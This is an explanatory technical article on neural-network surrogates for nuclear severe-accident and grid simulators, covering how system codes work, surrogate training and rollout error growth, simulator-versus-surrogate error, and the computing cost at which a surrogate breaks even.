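# Neural-network surrogates for physics simulators in safety-critical plants: accuracy, cost and understanding

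## What a plant simulator computes and why a faster substitute is wanted

A neural surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slower computer program, usually a physics simulator. Engineers run the slow program many times and collect its inputs and outputs. They then train the network until it returns nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. The trained network runs in a small fraction of the time. Surrogates exist for nuclear plants, power grids, aircraft, rivers and the weather. Predictions about nuclear accidents are hard to check because the accidents that matter most have happened only a handful of times.

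On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because the products of fission go on decaying, and without cooling this heat boils the water away from the fuel. Staff in that position want a timetable. They need to know when the water will drop below the top of the fuel, when the hot metal will start to react with steam and give off hydrogen, and how long the steel vessel around the core will hold. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, joined with Sandia National Laboratories to run a simplified version of this accident, with almost no intervention by operators, on two simulators. One was EPRI's own MAAP and the other was Sandia's MELCOR. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) reports these times, in hours after the earthquake:

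| Event | MAAP | MELCOR |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Hydrogen production begins | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| First fuel assemblies collapse | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Bottom of the vessel dries out | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Bottom of the vessel fails | 12.6 | 14.5 |

EPRI calls this reasonable agreement and explains it by the energy balance, in which decay heat largely determines how fast water boils off and steel heats up, whatever a program's other errors.

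### Cells, balances and closure relations

MAAP and MELCOR are system codes, programs that simulate a whole plant by solving physical balance equations together with fitted formulas. Other system codes, such as RELAP5, concentrate on the cooling system before the core melts. The *RELAP5/MOD3 code manual* lists pipe breaks, loss of outside power and loss of feedwater among the events the code covers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documents its own code of this kind, TRACE, in unusual detail in the *TRACE V5.0 Theory Manual*, which is a good guide to how such programs work.

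An analyst first describes the plant as a set of connected components (pipes, pumps, valves, the reactor vessel) and cuts each of them into cells. For every cell the code stores average values: a pressure, a temperature for the liquid and another for the gas, their velocities, and the fraction of the volume that gas occupies. It then balances mass, momentum and energy. Whatever flows into a cell, minus whatever flows out, plus whatever appears inside, must equal the change in what the cell holds. Water and steam can move at different speeds and sit at different temperatures, so each gets its own three balances, which makes six equations. The mass balance for the gas reads

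$$\frac{\partial(\alpha\rho_g)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\alpha\rho_g V_g) = \Gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is the gas fraction, $\rho_g$ the density of the gas, $V_g$ its velocity and $\Gamma$ the rate at which water turns into steam. The liquid has the same equation with $1-\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$ and $-\Gamma$ on the right, so that every kilogram that leaves the water arrives in the steam.

To use this equation the code needs a value for $\Gamma$. TRACE computes it from the heat that crosses the surface between water and steam, and on the liquid side that heat is

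$$q_{il} = h_{il}\,a_i\,(T_{sv} - T_l)$$

Here $T_l$ is the temperature of the liquid, $T_{sv}$ the boiling temperature at the local steam pressure, $a_i$ the contact area per unit of volume and $h_{il}$ a heat-transfer coefficient. The balance equations determine the temperatures but not $a_i$ and $h_{il}$, which depend on whether the steam travels as small bubbles, as long slugs or as a fast stream inside a film of water. A cell is much too coarse to resolve these flow patterns, so developers use closure relations, formulas fitted to experiments that supply quantities the balance equations leave undetermined. Friction at the pipe wall and heat transfer from fuel to coolant also need closure relations.

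With the closure relations in place, the code solves the equations of all the cells together. It guesses the new state, computes how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. It does this for each time step until the simulated accident ends.

A system code is therefore itself an approximation, and the manual is frank about where it gives way. The closure relations in TRACE come from steady-state data, and the code applies them at each instant of a transient as if the flow had had time to settle. Each cell replaces the average of a product by the product of averages, which for smooth (laminar) flow in a round pipe makes the momentum flux 25% too low. The equations leave out friction between the fluid in neighbouring cells, so TRACE cannot reproduce circulation inside a large open space however finely the analyst divides it. The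 manual's general rule is that such codes are "only applicable within their assessment range", meaning the conditions in which developers have compared them with experiments. (Regulators build their acceptance of a code on comparisons of this sort.)

Severe accidents, which involve extensive core damage, are harder to simulate with this method. MAAP and MELCOR represent the plant as fairly large volumes joined by flow paths, and they use empirical formulas for the detail. They also have to model much more than water and steam. *Status of MELCOR 2.2 and Plans For MELCOR 3.0* (Gauntt, 2019) lists the heating and collapse of the core, the attack of molten fuel on concrete, the burning of hydrogen and the spread of radioactive material through the buildings.

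### Where run time hurts

How long a run takes depends on the number of cells, the size of the time steps and how violent the simulated events are. Gauntt reports that MELCOR runs commonly take one or two days and can take one or two weeks. That is acceptable for studying a single accident, which is all that much safety analysis requires.

Risk analysis needs more simulations. A classical risk study works through a limited list of accident sequences fixed in advance. A dynamic study lets the sequence branch whenever a valve may stick or an operator may act late, and each branch needs its own simulation. Li, Mosleh and colleagues, working with Sandia and the NRC, built a tool for dynamic studies around MELCOR. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of accident trajectories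 needed in the tens of thousands. At one day per run, ten thousand MELCOR simulations would take 27 years on one processor, or a little over three months on a hundred.

A European project on severe-accident uncertainty asked 23 organisations to vary the uncertain inputs of their codes and see how far the results spread. Under a standard statistical rule due to Wilks, an analyst needs at least 93 random samples to be 95% confident that the range from the lowest result to the highest covers 95% of all possible results. *Uncertainty quantification for severe-accident reactor modelling* (Brumm, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) describes about 100 runs as a large effort for most codes and computing environments. Crashes added to the difficulty, because dropping failed runs can bias the statistics. The Spanish centre CIEMAT lost 35 of its 93 MELCOR runs, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency lost 180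 of 340. The exception was MAAP, which EPRI ran 500 times without a crash, so the case for a surrogate is weaker where a fast code like MAAP is adequate.

Calibration also requires many simulator runs, because an engineer has to try many combinations of uncertain inputs to match the simulator to measured data. Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, estimate thousands to tens of thousands of runs. Their surrogate, a statistical model rather than a neural network, reduced the computation for each trial by a factor of about 3,000.

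Control rooms face a tighter limit, since a forecast of the next hour has to arrive well within the hour. Predictive control needs even more speed because the controller tries many candidate actions on a model, applies the one with the best forecast, and starts again shortly afterwards. All the trial runs must fit between one decision and the next. Jeong and colleagues name operator support and autonomous control among the uses for which system codes are too slow.

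Training simulators have a simpler requirement: they must run at least as fast as the plant. This does not always require a surrogate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the simulator maker Corys got MELCOR to run in real time inside a full training simulator by limiting the number of hydraulic nodes, which made the plant model coarser. *AI for nuclear*, a presentation by the European project ASSAS, gives a target speed-up of more than four times for ASTEC, another severe-accident code.

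Whether a power-grid simulator is fast enough depends on how often its results are needed. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) assessed a medium-sized test grid against 708 possible failures of one or two elements. This took about 400 core-hours, or a day on a 16-core workstation, and roughly €120 of rented computing. The French grid has just under 2,000 possible single failures, and each simulation takes up to a minute. If each failure needed about 800 simulations, as comparable failures did on the test grid, a first study would take at most about 27,000 core-hours, or €8,000 of computing. A planner can run such a study once a year, but it is too slow for an operator who wants updated results every 15 minutes.

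### Fitting a network to examples

A surrogate is a faster model fitted to imitate the outputs of a slower one. For example, the slow model might be a system code that calculates the highest temperature the fuel reaches, given the size of a pipe break and the delay before the emergency pumps start. A neural network estimates that temperature from the same two inputs by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions allow a network with enough weights to follow very complicated curves, whereas without them the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula.

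Training sets the weights. The network starts with random ones and gives useless answers. A training program compares each answer $f_\theta(x_i)$ with the simulator's answer $y_i$ for the same inputs $x_i$ and computes the average squared difference over $N$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\| y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\right\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would make $L$ smaller, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Jeong and colleagues trained a surrogate for a Korean reactor design with this kind of squared-error measure, on 11,000 MAAP simulations of a single type of accident. No balance of mass or energy appears in the formula. Whatever physics the finished network respects, it respects because the examples did.

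The reliability of the network's predictions depends heavily on which training examples the engineers chose. If the training runs covered breaks between 5 and 20 centimetres wide, a prediction for 12 centimetres is interpolation, meaning that it lies inside the region the training data cover. A prediction for 30 centimetres is extrapolation, outside that region, where no training data constrain the network. The boundary is harder to see with several inputs. Training may have included large breaks and long pump delays but never both together, and a case that combines them can then be an extrapolation even though each value is within its training range.

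### Two errors that add up

Engineers usually judge a surrogate on simulator runs that they held back from training. Such a test measures the surrogate error, the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. Whoever relies on the prediction also cares about the simulator error, the gap between the simulator and the plant. With $s$ for the surrogate's prediction, $m$ for the simulator's and $p$ for what the plant really does,

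$$s - p = (s - m) + (m - p)$$

Suppose the coolant leaving a core will reach 640 °C, but the simulator predicts 610 °C and the surrogate 612 °C. The surrogate is tested against the simulator, so its test error is an excellent 2 degrees even though its prediction is 28 degrees too low. If the safety limit is 630 °C, the surrogate predicts a comfortable margin when the plant is about to exceed the limit. A cruder surrogate that predicted 625 °C would have a test error of 15 degrees but would, by luck, be closer to the true temperature. Training on more runs from the same simulator can bring the surrogate's prediction closer to 610 °C, but only measurements can reveal the simulator's own 30-degree error.

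Yao and colleagues assessed the surrogate's error separately from the simulator's. They worked on NACIE, an Italian test loop about nine metres tall in which a tonne of molten lead–bismuth circulates by buoyancy. Their surrogate reproduced the simulator's temperatures and flows with normalised errors below 2%. They also used the surrogate to calibrate the simulator against measurements from the loop, then ran both models with the calibrated inputs and compared each with the experiment. Calibration reduced the bias and improved the agreement. A surrogate can therefore help reduce the simulator's error if measurements are available. The measurements also contain errors; for example, the experimenters had no direct reading of the flow and inferred it from the heat balance, to within about 5%.

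There is very little data to calibrate a meltdown simulation against. Brumm and colleagues note that many experiments cover single phenomena but few cover a whole plant. Comparing MAAP and MELCOR gives some idea of how large the simulator error may be. The two codes roughly agree on the timing of events but much less on the events themselves. MELCOR typically predicts about twice as much hydrogen inside the vessel as MAAP, so at least one of them must be wrong by a third or more. In MAAP simulations of Fukushima Unit 1, practically the whole core poured out of the vessel as superheated liquid in about five seconds. In MELCOR simulations it came out over more than an hour, and 56% of it was solid. The MAAP pour could soon melt through the containment's steel liner if the floor was dry, while the MELCOR pour would spread far more slowly.

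EPRI traces these differences to modelling choices. Developers had checked both codes against similar fuel-melt experiments, but none was at reactor scale, and the two teams extrapolated differently. In MAAP, molten material can fill the gaps in a debris bed, which leaves less surface to give off heat. In MELCOR, the debris stays a heap of particles of fixed diameter, so it keeps losing heat to the steam and more hot metal stays exposed to react.

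Choices of this kind can matter more than uncertainty about ordinary numerical inputs. EPRI's 500 MAAP runs varied 232 parameters, and Brumm and colleagues report that the two with the most effect on the release of radioactive caesium iodide were on/off switches. One controls whether molten core material can move sideways, and the other whether gas and pools of water in the containment exchange mass and heat. A surrogate trained on runs with a switch in one position will reproduce the results of that setting, and it will score well when tested on more runs of the same kind. Jeong and colleagues measure every error of their surrogate against MAAP, so even an error of zero would leave the disagreement between MAAP and MELCOR unchanged.

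## How a neural surrogate is trained and run forward in time

A surrogate can only learn to imitate behaviour that appears in its training data, and plants have recorded very few accidents. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for using simulators instead: accidents are rare, and nobody can provoke one in a commercial plant to collect data. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened in three different kinds of reactor, so even together they would not make a training set for any one plant. Records of normal operation are plentiful, but none covers a core that has lost its water. Real measurements can also differ from simulated ones, for instance by being noisier, as *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power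 Plants* points out.

Qi and colleagues wrote a script to run 1,217 accident simulations in PCTRAN, a desktop plant simulator. Each run covered about 4,000 simulated seconds, and together they took more than 1,350 hours on an ordinary computer, so the simulator ran roughly in real time. The researchers left out cases in which safety equipment fails on top of the initial accident because there were too many combinations, but surrogates for severe accidents must be trained on those cases.

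### Choosing and sampling the scenarios

The engineer first decides what will vary from run to run. Several Korean groups have studied a total loss of component cooling water, which cools pumps and heat exchangers in the safety systems. Joo, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated prediction of severe accident progression*, let six safety components fail at random times during a 72-hour accident of this kind. They also let operators start each of three emergency measures at a random time: injecting water into the steam generators, lowering the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and injecting water into that system. The last variable was a leak at the seals of the main coolant pumps, which began after one hour in about 89% of the runs.

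Bae, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Total Loss of Component Cooling Water*, simulated 12,000 such accidents with MAAP. They added rules linking events, so that a failed component stays failed and even a working injection pump delivers nothing once its water tank is empty.

Sorting each of the ten event times into just five bands, four for the quarters of the 72 hours and one for "never", gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. The 11,000 runs would cover about one in a thousand of them. The network has to interpolate across the rest, so it matters how evenly the runs are spread. Random points form clusters and leave gaps. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the MISO Strategy*, chose 10,000 scenarios for a different Korean reactor by maximin sampling, which pushes the closest points as far apart as possible. The ASSAS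 project uses Sobol sequences, series of points constructed to fill a space evenly. Stakhanova and Dressner (2025), in *ASSAS*, list ten quantities that the project varies, most of them the times of operator actions, with a range for each and constraints between them. For example, a relief valve has to open partially before it opens completely. The project plans to run 1,000 ASTEC samples for each of two accident types. Its first 1,102 stored runs produced about 77 terabytes of raw output, roughly 70 gigabytes a run, so the engineers also have to choose which outputs to keep.

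Because the timing is random, operators in some of the runs by Bae and colleagues take measures to protect the reactor vessel after it has already failed. The team kept these runs because they wanted to use the surrogate to train a program that learns by trial and error when to take each measure, and such a program starts with random timings. A good average score on these scenarios applies to the sampler's mix of accidents, which may be quite unlike the mix a plant would face.

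### Scaling, training and holding runs back

Plant variables come in very different units and sizes. Without some adjustment, a pressure in pascals would swamp a water level in metres in the squared-error formula, and the training program would neglect the level. The usual remedy is to rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

An error of 0.01 in these normalised units is 1% of the variable's range, or 0.16 megapascals for a pressure that ranges over 16 megapascals.

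The training program then adjusts the weights in repeated passes through the data. After each pass, it measures the error on a validation set, which is data not used to adjust the weights. If that error stops improving, further training would only fit quirks of the training runs. Song and colleagues stopped training after ten passes without improvement. Researchers measure the accuracy they report on a separate test set, which they don't use until the end. Bae and colleagues used 9,600 scenarios for training, 1,200 for validation and 1,200 for testing.

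Engineers have to split the data into training and test sets by whole scenarios. Two moments a few seconds apart in the same accident are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test mostly measures memorisation. *Artificial neural network for predicting nuclear power plant dynamic behaviors* (El-Sefy, Yosri and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of this problem. It describes a small network with eleven hidden units, trained to predict the fuel temperature and steam pressure of a pressurised water reactor. The group, at McMaster University, simulated 32 mild disturbances of 80 seconds each, in eleven variants, then pooled all the moments and divided them at random, so the test points had near neighbours in the training set.

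They also ran five new disturbances, which is a better test, and the network stayed within 1.6% of the simulator. But each new disturbance lay between ones in the training set. For instance, a 7.5% change in the steam valve fell between training cases of 5% and 10%.

### A whole curve at once or one step at a time

One of the two ways a surrogate can forecast an accident is one-shot prediction, in which the network returns the whole future curve in a single pass. Jung, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension for Long-Horizon Forecasting in Nuclear Power Plants*, forecast 25 plant variables over 1,500 time steps (about two and a half hours), or 37,500 numbers in total. They first trained one network to compress each simulated future into a short list of numbers and rebuild the curves from that list. They then trained a second network to estimate the list from five recent snapshots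 of the plant.

The typical (root-mean-square) error, in scaled units, fell from 0.072 with a list of four numbers to 0.031 with eight, then stayed between 0.025 and 0.028 with sixteen to sixty-four. With only four numbers, the rebuilt curves smoothed over complicated events.

A one-shot forecast never takes its own output as input, so an error at minute ten does not feed into minute eleven. However, it cannot account for later changes in the plant. The forecast by Jung and colleagues depends only on the five snapshots, so if an operator opens a valve half an hour later, the forecast no longer applies and the network has to make a new one from new snapshots.

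In a step-by-step forecast, the network predicts the plant's state one time step ahead. The program adds that prediction to the input, drops the oldest entry, and runs the network again. Repeating this produces a long forecast called a rollout. Bae and colleagues chose this form because new events can enter at any step, and their learning program has to be able to act at any moment and get a response.

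### The 72-hour surrogate of Jeong and colleagues

Jeong and colleagues built a surrogate that simulates severe accidents by rollout. They used 11,000 MAAP runs of a total loss of component cooling water at the OPR1000, a pressurised water reactor, and set aside 1,100 of them for testing. Each run covers 72 hours. At every time step, normally 15 minutes, the network receives ten continuous variables that operators can read in the control room, including the water level in the reactor vessel, the containment pressure and the highest core exit temperature. It also receives ten on/off signals, seven for safety equipment and three for emergency measures.

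Write $c_t$ for the continuous variables at step $t$, $b_t$ for the on/off signals and $x_t=[c_t;\,b_t]$ for both together. The network predicts only the continuous part, from a window of the last ten steps:

$$\hat{c}_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_{t-9},\dots,x_t)$$

The program then builds the next input, $\hat{x}_{t+1}=[\hat{c}_{t+1};\,b_{t+1}]$, from the predicted continuous variables and the known on/off variables. MAAP supplies the first ten states, which cover 2.25 hours. After ten steps of the rollout, the window contains no MAAP values for the continuous variables. The rollout predicts 279 states in total, covering the remaining 69.75 hours.

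The network is a Transformer, which computes, for each step in the window, how much weight to give each earlier step. A final stage averages the ten processed steps, again with learned weights, and converts the result into a prediction. When Jeong and colleagues instead predicted from the last step alone, as many designs do, the median rollout score fell from 0.919 to 0.461. They also examined the weights as a partial guide to what the network responds to.

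A network of this kind has a one-step error, measured on a single prediction made from correct inputs, and a rollout error, measured when the network takes its own earlier predictions as inputs. In normalised units, the mean absolute error was 0.0030 for one step and 0.0257 for a rollout, more than eight times as large. For a pressure with a 16-megapascal range, these errors are about 0.05 and 0.4 megapascals.

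An average over all scenarios hides the bad ones, so Jeong and colleagues also scored each test scenario separately with R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the MAAP value, $\hat{y}$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the variable's average over the scenario. The sums run over all time steps and all ten variables. A perfect rollout scores 1, and a rollout that scores below 0 is worse than predicting each variable's average throughout the scenario.

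The team trained the network four times, changing only the random numbers used in training, including the starting weights. The median R² averaged 0.947 over the four networks. On average, 3.8% of the 1,100 test scenarios had an R² below zero, with counts of 35, 53, 30 and 51 for the four networks. The team's reference network scored below about 0.65 on a tenth of the scenarios and 0.99 or better on 18.9%.

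R² pools ten variables over three days, so a rollout can score well and still get a safety-relevant moment wrong. Jeong and colleagues therefore checked the core-exit temperature on its own. A rollout failed this check if its peak was off by more than 100 K, if it reached 1,477 K more than an hour before or after MAAP did, or if only one of the two reached that temperature. In one half of the test set, 3.3% of the rollouts had an R² below zero, but 21.3% failed the temperature check. Conversely, the scenario with the lowest R², −1.8, had a peak temperature only 39 K from MAAP's. I would put more weight on the temperature check, because operators would act on the temperature.

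Some variables are harder to predict than others. An earlier version of the network had a median R² of 0.90 over all ten variables but 0.61 over those that guide the emergency measures. On most steps the surrogate also underpredicted escalating variables, which is the unsafe direction. Joo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with other networks in *Improving Accuracy of a Machine Learning Approach for Forecasting Severe Accidents*. They trained a separate network for each variable, so that a weight change that helped one could not harm another. This cut the error by 43% on average, but the vessel water level and the core-exit temperature, the two variables that bear most directly on the state of the core, remained hard to predict.

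### How errors build up

Errors grow in a rollout because every prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Let $e(n)$ be the error after $n$ steps. The next step passes on some multiple $a$ of that error and adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ of its own:

$$e(n+1) = a\,e(n) + \varepsilon$$

Starting from a correct state, so that $e(0)=0$, and for any $a$ other than 1, this gives

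$$e(n) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a}$$

This example uses values of $a$ chosen for illustration, not measured on any surrogate. It assumes $\varepsilon = 0.003$, about the one-step error of Jeong and colleagues, and a rollout of 279 steps. If $a = 0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the inherited error, and the total levels off near $0.003/0.1 = 0.03$, coming within a tenth of that level after 22 steps. If $a = 1$, old errors remain, and new errors of the same sign add up to 0.84. If $a = 1.01$, each step enlarges the inherited error by 1%. The error passes 1, the variable's whole range, at step 148, and by step 279 the formula gives 4.5. Only the first surrogate would be useful, although all three would have the same one-step error.

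The size of $a$ depends partly on the plant. Errors in a temperature that settles towards the boiling point tend to shrink. Errors in the water level of a tank persist, since a level that is 10 centimetres too high stays too high until something else changes. Near a threshold, such as when the top of the fuel emerges from the water, a small error in the level can become a large error in the temperature. In a real rollout, $a$ therefore changes as the accident goes on, errors in one variable cause errors in others, and some errors cancel.

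The equation also treats $\varepsilon$ as constant, which is optimistic. In the simplest training method, called teacher forcing, every training input comes from the simulator. Once a rollout has drifted, the network receives combinations of values that MAAP may never produce, and no training example constrains its output there. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the typical error across scenarios rose from 0.0016 at the first step to 0.083 at the last.

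One-step error can therefore mislead an engineer who is choosing between networks. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues reported only one-step errors in *Enhanced High-Resolution Prediction Surrogate Modeling with an Interpretable Attention Mechanism* (May 2026), a conference paper on the same design. By that measure, the Transformer clearly beat older networks at 15-minute steps. In their full-length paper, Jeong and colleagues treat that comparison as only a sanity check. They also list nineteen variants of the network, all trained with teacher forcing. Compared with the variant that had the lowest one-step error, the variant with the best rollouts had a squared one-step error about 30% higher but a squared rollout error one-sixth as large. Each variant was trained only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a sixfold gap is hard to attribute to chance.

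### Time steps, windows and imperfect inputs

Shorter time steps make each prediction easier, because less happens in five minutes than in an hour, but they also require more predictions to cover the same period, which gives errors more chances to build up. The table gives Jeong and colleagues' results for four time steps. The one-step errors come from the version trained with teacher forcing and a three-step window (window length barely affects one-step error). The other columns come from the final training method with a ten-step window, with one training run per row.

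| Time step | States in 72 hours | One-step error | Rollout error | Median R² | Scenarios with R² below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 73 | 0.0070 | 0.0170 | 0.963 | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 145 | 0.0045 | 0.0189 | 0.967 | 1.9% |
| 15 minutes | 289 | 0.0032 | 0.0257 | 0.938 | 3.2% |
| 5 minutes | 865 | 0.0022 | 0.0457 | 0.919 | 5.8% |

Shortening the time step from 60 minutes to 5 cuts the one-step error by a factor of about three but requires twelve times as many steps, and the rollout error nearly triples. Joo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 with three older types of network. With the shorter steps, the error grew most for vessel water level and containment pressure.

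The hourly surrogate is not necessarily the best, though, because its score counts only one state per hour, and a core can uncover and heat up between two of them. Among steps of 15 minutes or less, Jeong and colleagues chose the combination of step and window with the fewest scenarios scoring below zero, because they consider rare large failures more important than typical accuracy. They made this choice on the same 1,100 scenarios that supply the accuracy figures, so those figures probably overstate the accuracy a little.

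The length of the window has little effect on a single step but a large effect on a rollout. At 15-minute steps, 15.8% of the scenarios scored below zero with a window of three steps and 3.2% with a window of ten. Bae and colleagues gave a plain network only the current state, and its rollouts did not resemble the MAAP curves. A convolutional network (a type first developed for images) with a window of six steps did far better, but the two networks differed in other ways, so the window may not explain the whole gap. A longer window probably helps because the control-room variables do not describe the plant completely. MAAP also tracks quantities such as how much of the core has melted. Two accidents can show the same readings at one moment but be heading in different directions, and the recent past helps to tell them apart.

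Training can also prepare a network to handle its own errors. Jeong and colleagues did this with scheduled sampling. The network first predicts the newest row of the window from the nine rows before it. With a certain probability, the training program replaces the true row with this prediction before the network predicts the next state as usual. This probability rises from zero to one half over the first eight passes through the data. The target is still MAAP's true next state, so the network learns to correct for small input errors, which should lower $a$ in the equation above. Only the newest row is replaced, so training never runs through a full rollout.

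Compared with the version trained by teacher forcing, the version trained with scheduled sampling had a lower mean rollout error (0.0257 against 0.0413), a higher median R² (0.938 against 0.899) and fewer scenarios with R² below zero (3.2% against 9.7%). The one-step error hardly changed, which suggests that the gain came from errors building up more slowly. However, the share of near-perfect rollouts (R² of 0.99 or more) fell from 23.0% to 18.9%. The two versions also differed in batch size and in when training stopped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scheduled sampling. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because four more networks trained with teacher forcing did worse still, with R² below zero in 11.2% to 17.2% of scenarios. Bae and colleagues used a simpler method with a similar aim, adding random noise to the training inputs with a standard deviation of up to 3% of each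 variable's range.

Even the final version fails often enough that Jeong and colleagues added a screen that sends doubtful scenarios back to MAAP.

### The supplied actuation times

All these accuracy figures depend on data from the simulator. At every step of the rollout, the program gives the network the true on/off signals for that moment, taken from the event log of the MAAP run that the surrogate is supposed to replace. Jeong and colleagues therefore describe the task as imitating a trajectory when the timeline of actions is already known.

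Some of these times are fair to supply as inputs. An analyst who wants to know what happens if a feedwater pump stops after 33 hours can enter 33 hours. The analyst can also enter the time when operators start an emergency measure, although in these runs two of the three measures could begin only when the pressure allowed it.

Other times depend on how the accident unfolds. Safety injection, the charging pump and the containment spray start automatically when a measured quantity reaches a set value. Their start times aren't known until the pressures have been calculated, which is what the surrogate is meant to do. The network can also use these signals to correct a prediction that has drifted, because if the spray comes on at hour 20, the containment pressure has presumably just reached the level that triggers it.

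To see how much the rollouts depend on the signals, Jeong and colleagues took the version trained with teacher forcing and froze all ten signals at their values from the opening window, as if no equipment changed state for the rest of the three days. The median R² fell from 0.899 to −4.68. The test is harsh because it gives the network false information about the pumps instead of withholding it, so wrong predictions are to be expected. Still, it shows that the ten control-room variables and the opening two hours are far from enough to determine the rest of the accident.

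The McMaster network of 2021 had a more extreme form of the same dependence. El-Sefy and colleagues gave it the reactor's power, its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink), two coolant temperatures and the valve setting at each moment, and it returned the fuel temperature and steam pressure for that same moment. All the inputs came from the simulator, so the network could not run ahead of it.

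An engineer could add the plant's trigger rules to the newer surrogate's rollout, so that the spray starts when the predicted containment pressure reaches the set value. The surrogate would then need only the times that an analyst can choose. But if the predicted pressure were slightly too low, the spray would start late or never, and the error would carry into every later prediction. The published error of 0.0257 does not include errors of this kind.

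## What the speed costs

Before engineers can use a surrogate, they must run the simulator to generate training data and then train the network. A network that produces results in milliseconds can therefore take more computing time in total than the simulator it replaces, unless people use it often enough.

### The break-even number

Suppose a study needs $N$ predictions. Let $c_{sim}$ be the cost of one simulator run, $c_{sur}$ the cost of one surrogate run, $n$ the number of training runs and $c_{train}$ the cost of training. The simulator alone would cost $N c_{sim}$. The surrogate costs $n c_{sim} + c_{train}$ before its first use and $c_{sur}$ for each use after that. The two totals are equal at

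$$N^* = \frac{n\,c_{sim} + c_{train}}{c_{sim} - c_{sur}}$$

and the surrogate saves computing only above this number. The denominator is always smaller than $c_{sim}$, so $N^*$ is larger than $n$ even if training is free. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review, puts this first among its findings: a surrogate trained on a thousand runs must replace more than a thousand. Extra speed hardly changes the result. A surrogate 10,000 times faster than its simulator has a break-even number only 1% lower than one that is 100 times faster.

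The 72-hour surrogate of Jeong and colleagues required 11,000 MAAP runs for training and testing. A dynamic risk study with 30,000 accident trajectories would therefore need at least 11,000 MAAP runs with the surrogate and 30,000 without it, so the surrogate would reduce the computation by a factor of at most 2.7, however fast the network is. An uncertainty study that needs only the 93 runs of Wilks's rule could never by itself avoid enough runs to make up for the 11,000. The formula also leaves out the computation used to train networks that engineers discard, such as the other variants that Jeong and colleagues compared, unless $c_{train}$ includes it.

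The break-even number can fall below $n$ if the training runs take less computation than the runs the surrogate replaces. *PTNO* (2026) describes such a case for the transport of particles, including neutrons in fusion plant designs. The simulator follows random particles, and its result becomes less noisy as it follows more of them. The network was trained on short, noisy runs that took 5,000 to 100,000 times less computation than fully converged ones, and it broke even after tens to a few hundred uses. That count omits the network's training time for the neutron problems, and it compares the network with a fully converged run rather than a shorter run that is as accurate as the network. The method also depends on the errors in the training runs averaging out. A system code run on a coarse grid makes systematic errors, and a network trained on such runs would learn them.

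### Framatome's core model

The French reactor builder Framatome has developed a system that helps operators adjust a reactor's power to changing demand for electricity. It uses predictive control with a model of the core. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2025) tested two faster substitutes for that model in *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models*.

The core model has 20 variables. Each of its six vertical layers has a neutron density, an iodine concentration and a xenon concentration. Xenon absorbs neutrons, and iodine decays into it over hours. The other two variables are the position of the control rods and the temperature of the coolant in the cold leg, which returns water to the reactor. The neutron density reacts far faster than the other variables, which makes the system stiff, so a conventional solver has to take many steps of a millisecond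 or less. The reference solver, IDAS, needs about 5 seconds to simulate 24 hours.

The first substitute is a Transformer that predicts only the neutron density, while a conventional integrator updates the slow variables in 60-second steps. Its training penalized both the usual data error and violations of the known equations. Training used 315 transients of 24 hours, and testing used 79 others. Simulating a day took 0.0038 seconds, about 1,300 times faster than with IDAS.

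The average error on the test transients was 0.13, with a spread of 0.11. The paper labels this a mean squared error per minute but gives it in per cent of nominal power, so a typical deviation might be 0.13% or the square root of that number, 0.36%. Either would be small, although an average does not show how large the error was in the worst minute of the worst transient. A day contains 1,440 steps of 60 seconds, so the reported run time works out to under three millionths of a second per step. A Transformer could hardly run that fast one step at a time, so it probably processed several steps or several transients together.

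The 394 runs for training and testing would take IDAS 1,970 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The paper gives no training time, so one hour (3,600 seconds) serves here as an assumption:

$$N^* = \frac{1970 + 3600}{5 - 0.0038} \approx 1{,}115$$

With ten hours of training, the break-even number would be about 7,600 runs. A predictive controller can reach that quickly. If it tried 200 plans at each decision, it would pass 1,115 runs at the sixth decision and reach 7,600 at about the 38th. Total computing time also matters less in a control room than the wait at each decision. IDAS would take almost 17 minutes to run those 200 plans and the network less than a second, and the team could do all the training beforehand.

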